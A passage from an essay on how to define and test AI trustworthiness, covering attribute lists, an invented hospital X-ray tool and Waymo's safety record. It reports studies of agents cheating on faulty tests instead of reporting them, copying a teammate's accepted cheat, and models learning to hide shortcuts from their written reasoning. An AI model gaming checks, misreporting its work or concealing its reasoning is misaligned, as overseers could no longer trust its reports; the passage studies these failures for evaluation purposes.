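Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, asks when two AI systems are the same system and when a system remains the same after retraining. Ferrario's answer starts with the system's technical function, such as predicting a credit score from financial data, and adds a "trustworthiness profile", the collection of contracts that the system must uphold. The term "contract" comes from Jacovi and colleagues and means an explicit commitment set in advance, which need not be a legal document.

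Ferrario's sample contracts are specific. One is to keep accuracy above 90 per cent, and another is to limit the rate of false positives to 7.5 per cent across demographic groups. A third requires the system to be available 99.9 per cent of the time over any 30 days, with no interruption longer than ten minutes. A function written τ(t) then gives the system's level of trustworthiness at time t. In a toy case where accuracy is the only contract:

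- τ(t) = 1 if accuracy at time t is at least 90 per cent
- τ(t) = 0.5 if it is at least 70 per cent but below 90
- τ(t) = 0 if it is lower

Two systems count as the same at a given time if they have the same technical function, the same contracts and the same level. In one of Ferrario's imagined cases, two hospitals install copies of a tool that finds small fractures in X-rays. One hospital often retrains its copy on varied, carefully chosen images and evaluates it rigorously. The other retrains its copy rarely, on poorer data and without proper checks. After a while the copies perform differently, and on this account they are no longer the same system. The second hospital therefore can't rely on the first one's test results.

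This account is the most useful one for writing a definition, because it produces sentences that a tester can check at a stated time and place. Ferrario leaves the choice of sentences to the norms of the society that builds and uses the system. The single level can also hide differences between systems. In Ferrario's example, two parcel-sorting machines with different accuracy and safety count as identical if their overall levels match. A hospital should keep its contracts separate so that such differences stay visible.

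### Harmful functions and systems with many functions

A system that does a harmful job well is a difficult case for all of these accounts. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had AI agents build a news recommender that picks 50 articles from a test set of 90. The 50 most-viewed articles had about 4.3 million views in total, and 72 per cent of those articles were misinformation. A recommender whose function is to attract views would do its job best by recommending those 50.

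The recommender benefits the website, whose income helps to explain why such recommenders continue to exist, so it would still qualify if Kelp and Simion replied that an etiological function has to benefit someone. Under Hawley's account, a company that has promised its advertisers views and nothing else keeps its commitments by delivering them. Under Ferrario's, a profile with a single contract about views would give the recommender a perfect score. Someone could add readers' interests to any of these accounts, but those interests don't follow from the function of attracting views.

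Calling a recommender trustworthy is less likely to mislead if the claim says for whom and for what. "Trustworthy for advertisers who want views" may be true, and it is unlikely to make news readers think the recommender serves them. If the claim is meant to cover readers too, they need a commitment of their own. Srinivasan and colleagues set a target for this, with misinformation making up at most 5 per cent of the list. However, only 45 of the 90 articles were not misinformation, so any full list of 50 would contain at least 10 per cent and miss the target. Hawley's warning about taking on commitments too readily applies to anyone who sets such a target.

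General-purpose models raise the opposite problem, because they have no single function. People ask the same assistant to draft letters, correct code and interpret symptoms. Choi imagines a general AI that acquires a new function from its surroundings that neither its design nor its history explains. If the AI reliably helps people with this new task, it seems trustworthy at it, but on Kelp and Simion's account it has no obligation to perform that task. Counting every use that has ever benefited someone as a function would demand too much, because the assistant would then be obliged to be good at almost everything.

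A better approach is to make a separate claim for each use. Ferrario imagines a chatbot that answers general-knowledge questions in one country and then moves to another with stricter rules on acceptable language and sensitive topics. Engineers retrain it on regional data, add content moderation and write a new "user safety" contract. The chief executive calls the result another version of the same system, while the engineers say there are now two systems. Ferrario's account supports the engineers' view because the contracts differ. The drawback is that people will use a general assistant for things nobody has listed. Its supplier could make a few commitments that cover every use, add stricter ones for listed uses such as medical questions, and tell users plainly which uses it has not tested.

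### The same agents alone and in teams

Two studies from November 2026 show how much an attribute can depend on the setting. Both compare agents working alone with agents working alongside others. Agents are AI models that carry out tasks with tools such as a code editor.

Srinivasan and colleagues asked agents to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The work was done either by one agent or by a team of nine, with a project manager and eight programmers all running on the same model. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, with treatment costing $4,000 and discharge $500. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to meet the first target would bring the average cost to at least $1,445. The researchers typically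 ran each arrangement about 30 times per model to see which goal the agents favoured.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the study's five Anthropic models, the teams' software caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the lone agents' software did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On the news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 points for the others. A buyer could not have predicted either result by testing the model alone, and a team's good result on one task would have been a poor predictor of its result on the other.

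Catching fewer cases isn't necessarily a mistake, since software that treated everybody would catch every case but at enormous cost. But the records of the agents' work suggest that the teams often hadn't considered this trade-off. Teams of Mythos Preview agents were less likely than lone agents to run the finished software on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. Across all the models, these behaviours statistically account for 84 per cent of the gap on the sepsis task. They account for only 16 per cent on the recommender task, so they don't explain the gap in general. The researchers also observed these behaviours without controlling them.

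The researchers did control the remedy, in which the manager wrote a safety document and made one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's code. This brought the teams back to roughly the lone agents' level on the sepsis task, which group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably do. Changing who was responsible therefore made the software safer, although the model was the same.

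Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied cheating in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. Their instructions were to report any task they couldn't complete and not to write code just to get past the tests. In the main model, 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone. The rate was 94 per cent among agents who could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, and 4 per cent among those who saw only honest work.

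Being in a team did not by itself make agents cheat more. In the first round, before agents could see any teammate's work, 33 per cent of team agents cheated, but Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in their instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record without it. In teams of 256 with nothing in the record, 2 of 159 agents cheated. A buyer might never think to ask about the details that mattered, such as the wording of an instruction or a label on someone else's work.

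These results make it misleading to call attributes "internal", as some translations of the Chinese definition do. The models behaved differently in the two settings, although their weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how a model responds, were the same. The disposition to cheat after seeing an accepted cheat could still have been inside the model all along, with the team only triggering it. The model clearly matters, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But a test can reveal such a disposition only under the conditions that trigger it. Anyone who claims that a model follows the rules therefore has to state the conditions, and a test of one agent working alone supports a claim only about that setting.

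### Commitments for the X-ray tool

The invented X-ray tool now needs a specification of its own. The hospital, its radiologists, patients' representatives and the supplier might agree on this one:

| Part of the specification | Wording (invented) |
|---|---|
| Task | The tool flags urgent chest X-rays so that a radiologist reads them first. |
| For whom | It serves adult emergency patients and the radiologists who read their X-rays. |
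| Where | It works at this hospital, with the present scanners. |
| Safety and reliability | It misses at most 2% of urgent scans. |
| Explainability | It shows the image region behind each flag. |
| Accountability | The hospital logs every flag, and a named person answers for the tool. |

The limit of 2 per cent is stricter than the invented procurement contract in the previous section, which required the tool to flag at least 95 per cent of urgent X-rays. Out of 1,000 urgent scans, the new limit allows 20 misses instead of 50. Patients would prefer none, but a supplier couldn't keep that promise. A tool could meet the limit by flagging every scan, but it would then be useless for sorting the queue, so the hospital will also need to cap false alarms once it knows how many flags its radiologists can read promptly.

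The image region that the tool marks is meant for the radiologist, who can see at a glance whether it shows a lung or the edge of a pacemaker. Patients may also want an explanation, but it would probably have to come from a doctor.

A log of every flag omits the emergencies the tool misses, because they produce no flag. To find them, the named person would have to compare the log with the radiologists' reports on all the scans. That person should also be able to switch the tool off, since the safety lead in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams had the authority to change things as well as the responsibility for them.

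The specification doesn't cover a ten-year-old with a suspected collapsed lung. The tool might read the child's X-ray correctly, but nobody has claimed that it will, so the scan should go to a radiologist without waiting for a flag. New scanners, a second hospital or an AI agent that acts on the flags would also take the tool outside its context of use, and the hospital would have to test it again before repeating the claim.

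## Choosing which attributes count

The hospital's specification for its X-ray tool covers the four attributes in the Chinese definition but not patients' privacy. A tool could also meet the specification while working well for most patients and badly for a few. Before settling on the four attributes, the hospital should check what other lists include.

### The published lists

CAICT and JD Explore Academy go beyond their own definition later in the white paper and use five characteristics. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) has seven. In July 2026, NIST's website still carried this list, with a notice that the framework was being revised. A contract that refers to the list should therefore include the list's date. Kennedy-Mayo and Gord (2024), in *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024*, compare NIST's list with the European expert group's seven requirements and the OECD's 2019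 principles.

A newer Chinese list stresses human control. In September 2025 two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet regulator, released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which has an appendix called "Fundamental Principles for Trustworthy AI". The appendix begins with the principle that humans should "retain the final decision-making authority". Jiang (2025) writes in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* that the appendix also requires value alignment, meaning that a system's aims should match human values. The framework isn't binding, but Sheehan and Singer (2025) think, in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, that China will probably turn it into binding standards faster than the United States would.

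| List | What it names | What it adds to the four |
|---|---|---|
| CAICT and JD Explore Academy, definition (2021) | Safety; reliability; explainability; accountability | Nothing |
| CAICT and JD Explore Academy, five characteristics (2021) | Reliability and controllability; transparency and explainability; data protection; clear responsibility; diversity and inclusiveness | Control, transparency, data protection, inclusiveness |
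| NIST (2023) | Validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy; fairness, including the management of harmful bias | Validity, security, resilience, transparency, privacy, fairness |
| EU expert group (2019) | Human oversight and agency; safety and technical robustness; privacy and the governance of data; transparency; fairness, diversity and non-discrimination; social and environmental well-being; accountability | Human oversight, privacy, fairness, the well-being of society and the environment |
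| OECD (2019 wording) | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; human-centred values and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; accountability | Security, fairness, growth and well-being |
| China's Fundamental Principles (2025) | Principles that include human control, in first place, and value alignment | Human control, value alignment |

Kennedy-Mayo and Gord conclude that the EU group, the OECD and NIST agree on nine characteristics: accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, reliability, robustness, safety, security and transparency. Some of this agreement depends on interpretation. The OECD never mentions reliability, so Kennedy-Mayo and Gord infer it from "robustness, security and safety". They also treat privacy as part of the OECD's human-centred values, and explainability as part of the EU group's transparency.

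The number of headings is a poor measure of how much a list covers, but giving an attribute its own heading makes it harder to overlook. A supplier filling in a checklist has to write something under a "privacy" heading, whereas it can easily miss privacy if the word appears only in the notes on human-centred values.

### What the four attributes leave out

An extra attribute doesn't follow from the four if a tool could have all four and still lack it. In that case, the hospital has to add the attribute separately.

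Suppose the X-ray tool misses 20 of 1,000 urgent scans, the 2 per cent that its specification allows. It misses 12 of the 100 scans from patients over 80, but only 8 of the other 900. The tool meets its specification, although urgent scans from patients over 80 are more than 13 times as likely to be missed. It would fail a limit of 2 per cent for each age group, so one part of fairness is reliability applied to each group. Li and colleagues also report a requirement to treat subgroups equally, because a tool can perform equally well for men and women, and for old and young, and still perform worse for older women.

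Another part of fairness, the ability to contest a decision, could follow from accountability and explainability. But NIST points out that a system with balanced predictions may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities or make existing disparities worse. If the X-ray tool works only with new scanners, for instance, it will shorten the queue in wealthy districts first, and none of the four attributes rules that out.

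The four attributes don't guarantee privacy either. A supplier could copy every patient's X-ray for use in other products, document this carefully and sell a tool with all four attributes. The definition of safety that NIST uses concerns danger to life, health, property or the environment, and a copied X-ray usually endangers none of these. Accountability can even weaken privacy, because the hospital's log of every flag is one more store of patient data that could be stolen or copied. AI systems can also infer who someone is, or private facts about them, from data that seem harmless.

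The four attributes partly cover security. An attacker might alter an X-ray to fool the tool or corrupt the data it learns from, and either could make it miss emergencies. The hospital could treat this as a failure of safety or reliability if its tests include attacks. Stealing the model is different, because a thief can copy it without changing which X-rays it flags. Readers of the Chinese definition may take *anquan* to include security, but an English version should list security separately.

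Safety requires human control only if people use that control well. NIST mentions the ability to shut a system down or intervene among the practical ways to make it safe. Li and colleagues define human oversight as keeping a system under human control so that it doesn't harm people's health or basic rights. Both treat control as a way to prevent harm. But suppose radiologists who change the tool's reading order delay ten emergencies for every three they speed up. Safety would then be a reason to stop them, whereas the Chinese principles would still leave the final decision to a person. Anyone who wants human control even when it makes a system less safe has to list it as a separate attribute.

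Honesty is not a heading in the NIST, EU or OECD lists. The X-ray tool doesn't need a separate honesty requirement, because its output is only a flag and a marked region. A false flag is a failure of reliability, and a marked region that played no part in the decision is a failure of explainability. The requirement is more useful for agents that report on their own work. Many of Vaid's agents got code past a faulty test instead of reporting the problem, and a supplier might call such an agent reliable because its code passed. For assistants and agents, requiring honest reports explicitly is safer than hoping that a tester will treat honesty as part of reliability.

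### What counting papers can justify

A drafter might instead choose the attributes that researchers mention most often. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) searched AIES and FAccT, two conferences on the ethics and social effects of AI. They screened 235 papers containing the word "trustworthiness" and kept the 43 that contributed to understanding the concept.

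Mehrotra and colleagues sort the ideas of trustworthiness in the 43 papers into seven themes. Some papers base trustworthiness on transparency, others on audits and benchmarks, and others on justified reliance on a system that works well. The remaining themes are ethical concerns such as fairness, wider effects on society and their regulation, people's tendency to see AI as human, and established models such as Mayer's. Mehrotra and colleagues see a basic tension between transparency and technical robustness. For example, a hospital can trust an excellent X-ray tool that nobody understands if a good record is enough, but not if transparency comes first.

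They also counted how many of the 43 papers mention each attribute listed in an ISO standard on trustworthiness. Transparency appears in 21, accountability and explainability in 12 each, and safety and reliability in only 3 each. Safety and reliability make up half of the Chinese definition, and it would be odd to treat them as marginal in a tool that sorts emergencies just because few papers mention them. Mehrotra and colleagues ask whether it makes sense to study a system's trustworthiness without its safety.

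Li and colleagues' review of 34 earlier reviews gives a different ranking. Privacy appears in 17 of the 34, security in 13, explainability in 10 and fairness in 6. Reliability and accountability appear in 3 each, and human oversight in 2. The total of 21 attributes also needs some care because it includes four that are parts of others, such as confidentiality within security, and six general software qualities that only one review discusses.

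The rankings differ partly because the researchers looked in different places. FAccT stands for fairness, accountability and transparency, so its papers were likely to mention accountability. Li and colleagues' search terms for reviews of AI included "privacy" and "fair" as well as "trustworthy", but not "honest". A review of privacy could therefore enter their count without discussing trustworthiness.

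Results also depend on which terms the researchers merge. Li and colleagues treat transparency, explainability and interpretability as one attribute because they found little real difference in how researchers use the words. NIST defines them separately. Transparency covers what happened in a system, explainability covers how it reached a decision, and interpretability covers why it did so and what the decision means to the user. If Mehrotra and colleagues had merged transparency with explainability, the combined attribute would have appeared in 21 to 33 papers, depending on how many papers covered both. Mehrotra and colleagues got another ranking when they counted the values that the papers aim to promote. Fairness came second with 19 papers, although it doesn't appear in their counts for the ISO attributes.

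Counts like these are a good reason to consider an attribute. If 17 reviews discuss privacy, a hospital that has never thought about privacy should do so, and it will probably find methods for protecting it. But the counts don't measure how much an attribute matters. An attribute may be rare in papers on AI because engineers dealt with it long ago. Li and colleagues found no reliability requirement specific to AI, so they kept the ordinary definition from software engineering.

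### Testing a candidate

A better way to choose is to ask three questions about each candidate attribute. Would people still be justified in relying on the system without it? Does it add anything to the attributes already on the list? Can anyone check whether the system has it? For the X-ray tool, the answers differ for fairness, portability and value alignment.

The hospital could not justify relying on a tool that misses 12 per cent of emergencies in patients over 80, however well it performs on average. Fairness also adds something, as the example of the new scanners showed. Testers can check part of it by counting misses in each age group, as long as the hospital records patients' ages and has enough urgent scans from older people. They would need waiting times from several hospitals to check whether the tool widens the gap between districts. Fairness therefore belongs on the list, with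 one commitment on misses in each age group and another on the gap between districts.

Portability, one of the software qualities in Li and colleagues' framework, means that people can move a system to other hardware or another environment. It is distinct from the four attributes, and a tester can check it by installing the tool elsewhere. But it need not count as part of trustworthiness, because the hospital can be justified in relying on a tool that would be useless anywhere else. If the hospital plans to replace its computers, it can require portability in the purchase contract.

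It is harder to judge whether value alignment should count as an attribute. A tool that put wealthy patients first would be unacceptable however accurately it identified them, so some alignment is necessary. But safety, fairness and human control already express values, and nobody can check for any other values until someone specifies what they are and whose they are. Once they are specified, the general term "value alignment" adds little. For example, the hospital could require the tool to order X-rays only by medical urgency. A tester could then change the insurance details attached to an X-ray and see whether its place in the queue changes.

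Whether people can check an attribute should affect how it is described more than whether it is included. Mehrotra and colleagues found that 34 of the 43 papers they examined used no explicit method of verification or validation, so requiring an established method might exclude attributes that matter. An important attribute that nobody can yet test can stay on the list with a note that claims about it are unproven.

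The hospital would therefore add these rows to its specification:

| Addition | Wording (invented) |
|---|---|
| Fairness | The tool misses at most 2% of urgent scans in each listed patient group. |
| Privacy | The supplier uses patients' images only to run and test the tool at this hospital. |
| Security | Only authorised staff can change the tool or the images it reads. |
| Human control | A radiologist can read any scan out of order, and the named person can switch the tool off. |

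### Who gets to choose

These questions leave room for judgement, which people may use to suit themselves. A supplier whose tool does badly with older patients will prefer an average miss rate, while those patients would want a limit for their own age group. Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that trustworthiness is a "contested concept shaped by those with the power to define it". In one of their examples, staff at a rural clinic might care most that a tool works offline, whereas a large medical centre would want one that fits its existing systems. If only the medical centre helps to write the list, it may leave out offline use.

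Power can also affect what an agreed attribute means. Almost everyone can support "human control", but the phrase doesn't specify which humans have control. Sheehan and Singer think the Chinese framework partly reflects the Communist Party's fear that AI could escape human control, and therefore the party's control. In a hospital, "human control" might mean that a radiologist can overrule the tool or that a manager can overrule the radiologist.

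This dispute has legal consequences in the European Union. The AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, and two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the detailed standards. If the European Commission approves a standard and publishes a reference to it, the law presumes that companies following it comply with the requirements it covers. Choices about what to measure, or how precisely, can therefore determine what companies have to do.

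Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated this work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of meetings, and to make consultants disclose their clients. Outsiders have difficulty finding this information because CEN and CENELEC share their working documents only with participating bodies, and their online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert.

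In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Anjinho (2026), called for a meeting on whether the Commission has legal means to require more transparency from the standards organisations. The inquiry ended on 25 November with no finding of maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's case record (2026). Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that Anjinho had nevertheless asked the Commission for more openness. That request supports the complaint about secrecy, but it doesn't show that companies have shaped the standards to suit their own interests, because the inquiry was about the Commission's conduct.

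The evidence on who dominates is weak. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission admits that it has no official statistics on whom the experts represent. It cites a questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together make up more than half of the experts. But an independent expert may be a consultant with corporate clients, and the complainant wanted consultants to disclose such clients. A headcount also can't show who has the time and money to attend every meeting. The Commission itself reports that groups representing consumers, workers, small firms and the environment struggle with the length and cost of the process, even though EU grants cover most of their costs.

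There is nevertheless a good case for leaving much of the work to experts. The Commission argues that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes highly technical skills and knowledge of the industry, and that companies are the main users of those specifications. Its checklist for standards includes reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. Patients' representatives can say that a missed emergency matters more than a false alarm, but few could design a test that two laboratories would carry out the same way. More participation could also further delay standards that are already late.

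Public bodies can also overrule the experts. Experts had agreed on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but the Commission found it unsuitable for the AI Act's rules on quality management, partly because "risk" has a fundamentally different meaning in the standard than in the Act.

Even a technical rule can favour some attributes over others. Under the Commission's checklist, requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. This suits reliability but makes accountability harder to include. The Commission has separately requested a standard on quality management, which may partly make up for this.

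The objection about power therefore supports openness more than it supports excluding experts. The people who depend on a system should help to decide which failures matter, and experts should work out how to test for them. The two jobs overlap, because a limit of 2 per cent is both a technical figure and a decision about how many missed emergencies to accept. Mehrotra and colleagues recommend that developers explain why they chose particular attributes and measures, and doing so would help here. If the X-ray tool's supplier thinks the hospital sees too few patients over 80 to set a separate limit for them, it should explain why in writing. The patients' representatives could then reply that several hospitals should pool their scans.

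## Defining the four attributes so that each can be checked

A hospital and a supplier can sign a contract for a "reliable" X-ray tool and mean different things by the word. The hospital wants a tool that rarely misses an emergency, while the supplier's engineers may mean software that rarely crashes. To avoid this, the definition of each attribute must state what a tester should count.

### The same words in policy and research

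*The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI* (Probasco, Toney and Curlee, 2023), a paper from CSET, examines how often policymakers and engineers talk past each other in this way. Its title refers to a character in *The Princess Bride* who tells a companion that a word doesn't mean what he thinks it means. The researchers searched the titles and abstracts of 2.3 million AI papers from 2010 to 2021 for 13 terms, nearly all from NIST's framework, and found at least one in 14 per cent of the papers. For each term, they read the titles and abstracts of the 50 most cited papers from 2021 and compared the use of the word with NIST's definition.

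The results are milder than the title suggests, because researchers used most of the terms much as NIST does. But about a third of the papers on reliability, and half of those on safety, were about using AI to make something else reliable or safe, such as a tunnel-boring machine or a building site. An official who counted "safety" papers to see how much work goes into making AI itself safe could get a figure about twice too high. (That assumes the most cited papers are typical, which Probasco and colleagues don't claim.)

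Organisations disagree about what "explainability" means. Amazon's definitions of "explainability" and "interpretability" are nearly the reverse of NIST's, so a buyer who asks for an explainable tool could learn how it works or only what its output means.

Some translations of the Chinese definition call all four attributes "internal", a word that also needs a test. If a second hospital installs an exact copy of the X-ray tool, only what comes with the copy is internal to the tool, not what the hospital has to arrange for itself.

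### Reliability

Following an ISO standard, NIST defines something as reliable if it can do what is required of it without failing, over a stated period and in stated conditions. The hospital's specification requires the X-ray tool to miss at most 2 per cent of urgent scans from adult emergency patients.

Testers need to measure the share of urgent scans that the tool misses separately from the share of ordinary scans that it flags by mistake, because overall accuracy can hide missed urgent scans. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 X-rays the hospital takes in a year are urgent. A tool that never flagged anything would miss all 500 but still be 95 per cent accurate, because it would be right about the other 9,500.

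Even these rates are averages, and an average can hide how consistent a system is. If a system has a probability *p* of answering a question correctly on each try, and the tries are independent, then over *k* tries:

- the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
- the chance that every answer is correct is pᵏ

A system that is right 70 per cent of the time has a 99 per cent chance of getting at least one of four tries right, but only a 24 per cent chance of getting all four right. If it is right 97 per cent of the time, the chance of getting all four right is about 89 per cent. Developers showing what a model can do may quote its best result from several tries, but someone who uses it every day without checking the answers needs it to be right every time.

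Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this difference in 18 language models. Their 544 questions are easy for people and come in groups of four closely related versions. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 per cent when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and related versions. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once in four tries and succeeding consistently ranged from about 8 to 80 percentage points.

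A user who asks one of the test questions once has a 96 to 98 per cent chance of a correct answer, so these figures don't mean that the best models get 14 per cent of easy questions wrong. The questions are also harder for models than most easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built each group from a question that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries. Visual perception was involved in 73 per cent of the wrong answers, so the results are less relevant to a model used only to draft letters.

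A measure of consistency can also mislead. Take two invented X-ray tools that each miss 3 per cent of urgent scans. Tool A misses the same scans on every run, while tool B's misses are random. Over four runs, A catches 97 per cent of the urgent scans every time, but B catches only 89 per cent every time, so B looks less reliable. However, the hospital could run B twice and act on either flag, which would cut its misses to about 0.1 per cent (0.03 × 0.03) but raise more false alarms. Running A twice would not reduce its misses. Random misses are therefore sometimes easier to fix than consistent ones, and a tester should report whether a tool misses the same scans each time.

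Many image-reading tools always give the same answer for the same file, so testers of the X-ray tool would have to vary the image. They might take 1,000 urgent scans and make three altered versions of each: one slightly darker, one slightly tilted and one with slightly less contrast. Suppose the tool catches 98 per cent of the scans in each of the four versions, including the original, but catches only 930 of the 1,000 scans in all four. For nearly all of the other 70 patients, whether the tool flags the scan would then depend on changes that have nothing to do with their illness.

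Kelly and colleagues use "reliability" only for consistently correct output, not for whether the service is running. A tool that reads every image correctly but is down on Sunday nights could score perfectly on their kind of measure and still fail the ISO definition. For systems that run continuously, engineers often count failures per hour. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) gives a figure of about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour for safety-critical systems, or one failure in more than 11,000 years. He says that AI components alone can't currently guarantee that rate.

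An exact copy of the X-ray tool would give the same result for the same image at the second hospital. Its miss rate might still differ there, because the patients may be older or the scanners newer. Reliability is internal to the system once somebody has fixed the requirement and the conditions, and of the four it best fits the word "attribute".

### Safety

NIST's definition of safety, also from an ISO standard, is that a system should not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. To check this, testers have to work out what harm the system could do, how severe it would be and how often people are exposed to it. For each kind of harm, a simple estimate is:

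expected harm = exposure × chance of harm per exposure × severity

Two tools can be equally reliable but differ in how severe their errors are. Suppose each misses 20 of 1,000 urgent scans. Ten of the first tool's misses are collapsed lungs. The second misses one collapsed lung and 19 small pockets of fluid that can wait several hours. Both tools meet the 2 per cent limit, but the first is much less safe.

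Exposure depends largely on the hospital. If radiologists read every scan within the hour, a missing flag delays a patient by an hour at most, but if unflagged scans wait until Monday, the same mistake could kill someone.

Severity is the hardest part to quantify, because somebody has to decide how many delayed diagnoses are as bad as one death. Many safety reports count one category of harm at a time, which avoids the question. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, does this on its safety website. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. The rate of crashes that caused serious injury or death was 95 per cent below the human benchmark.

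The result is probably right about the direction and rough size of the difference. Waymo raised the human injury-crash rate to account for the estimated 32 per cent of such crashes that people never report to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about three quarters. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), an independent study of roughly 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

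A percentage reduction also depends on the human drivers in the comparison. Waymo's cars had more injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco (0.67) than in Phoenix (0.56). Yet the reduction was 90 per cent in San Francisco and 71 per cent in Phoenix, because the benchmark crash rate for human drivers was more than three times as high in San Francisco. Someone who read only the percentages would conclude that the cars drove more safely there.

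In November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways despite the company's good record. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May over how its cars detected construction zones. In June, it told the federal government about more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed freeway work zones. It later resumed the rides. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. On 11 November, the DMV restricted Waymo's permit, calling its driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide,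 which *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) also reports.

Waymo's crash record and the DMV's finding are compatible. The human benchmark leaves out freeways, so the 82 per cent figure doesn't compare the cars with human drivers there. The crash rate also counts harm that has happened, whereas the ISO definition covers putting people in danger. According to Waymo, the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, so it doesn't count as an injury crash. But a car that drives into a closed work zone endangers anyone working there, even if it stops in time.

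The cars also failed to do as required. Sifakis separates invariant goals, which a system must respect at all times, from transient goals, which end once the system achieves them. Avoiding collisions is an invariant goal, and finishing a parking manoeuvre is a transient one. A taxi that stays parked satisfies most invariant goals but takes no passengers anywhere. A car that crosses a police line may get its passenger home sooner, but it breaks a rule it should have followed throughout the journey. A crash rate doesn't include either kind of failure unless somebody gets hurt.

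Waymo warns on its website that its crash comparisons with human drivers aren't meant to settle whether its cars are safe enough. The company decides that through a separate process before releasing new software. For the X-ray tool, the hospital should count dangerous delays as well as injuries. It should also set an absolute limit on them, because a tool could be much safer than the old queue and still leave too many emergencies waiting.

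An AI system's safety depends only partly on the system itself. A copy of the X-ray tool at a second hospital would still tend to miss collapsed lungs, but the queue and the patients would be different. Waymo's figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault, so they also depend on other drivers. When the company took its cars off the freeways, it removed a danger to its passengers and to road crews there, whether or not it changed the software.

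### Explainability

People who ask for an explainable system may want different things. An engineer may want to understand the mechanism, which is the computation that turns an image into a flag. A radiologist may want a faithful explanation of one flag, meaning an account of what actually produced it. A salesperson may be content with a convincing explanation, which only has to persuade the listener. NIST's definition, that explainability represents "the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation", fits the engineer's need best. It also helps the radiologist if somebody can turn the mechanism into an account of a single case.

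An explanation can convince people without being faithful. Suppose the X-ray tool marks the top of a patient's left lung, and the radiologist looks there and sees that the lung has collapsed. The mark seems to explain why the tool flagged the image. But doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drainage tube, which shows up on X-rays, and many of the images used to train the tool may have come from patients who already had one. If the tool has learned to look for the tube, it marks that spot because of the tube rather than the collapse. It will then miss untreated patients, who need the flag most.

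Testers can check whether an explanation is faithful by changing what it refers to. They could cover the marked region of a scan with a grey patch and run the tool again. If that region produced the flag, the flag should disappear, but it should stay if they instead cover an equally large region elsewhere. In a hypothetical test on 200 flagged scans, the flag disappears 180 times when the testers cover the marked region and 10 times when they cover another one. They need the second result for comparison because a grey patch is unusual on an X-ray and could change the tool's output wherever it is.

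The tool that detects drains would still pass this test, because covering the marked region hides the drain along with the lung. To expose the fault, testers would have to erase only the drain or try the tool on patients who never had one. A good score therefore rules out only the alternatives that the testers thought of.

Language models can explain themselves in words, which makes it easier to mistake a convincing explanation for a faithful one. Many write out their reasoning before they answer, and a tester might count how often this reasoning mentions something improper. But if a developer penalises a model during training whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model may learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them. The tester's count would then fall, wrongly suggesting that the model had improved.

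Testers should therefore compare the reasoning with something they know independently. They could, for example, add a false hint to a question and see whether the model changes its answer. If it does and the hint doesn't appear in its reasoning, the reasoning isn't a faithful account of how it reached the answer. This test can expose unfaithful reasoning in the cases that testers set up, but it can't show that the reasoning is faithful in others.

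Research on explainability doesn't always aim at faithfulness. Probasco and colleagues found that many papers using the word belong to Explainable AI, a field that aims to design systems users can trust. But users can also trust a misleading explanation. A definition meant for testing should therefore include faithfulness and specify who must be able to understand the explanation.

A copy of the X-ray tool would produce the same marks by the same mechanism, so the faithfulness of the marks is internal to the tool. Whether anyone understands the marks depends on the radiologists at the second hospital, who may need training to read them.

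### Accountability

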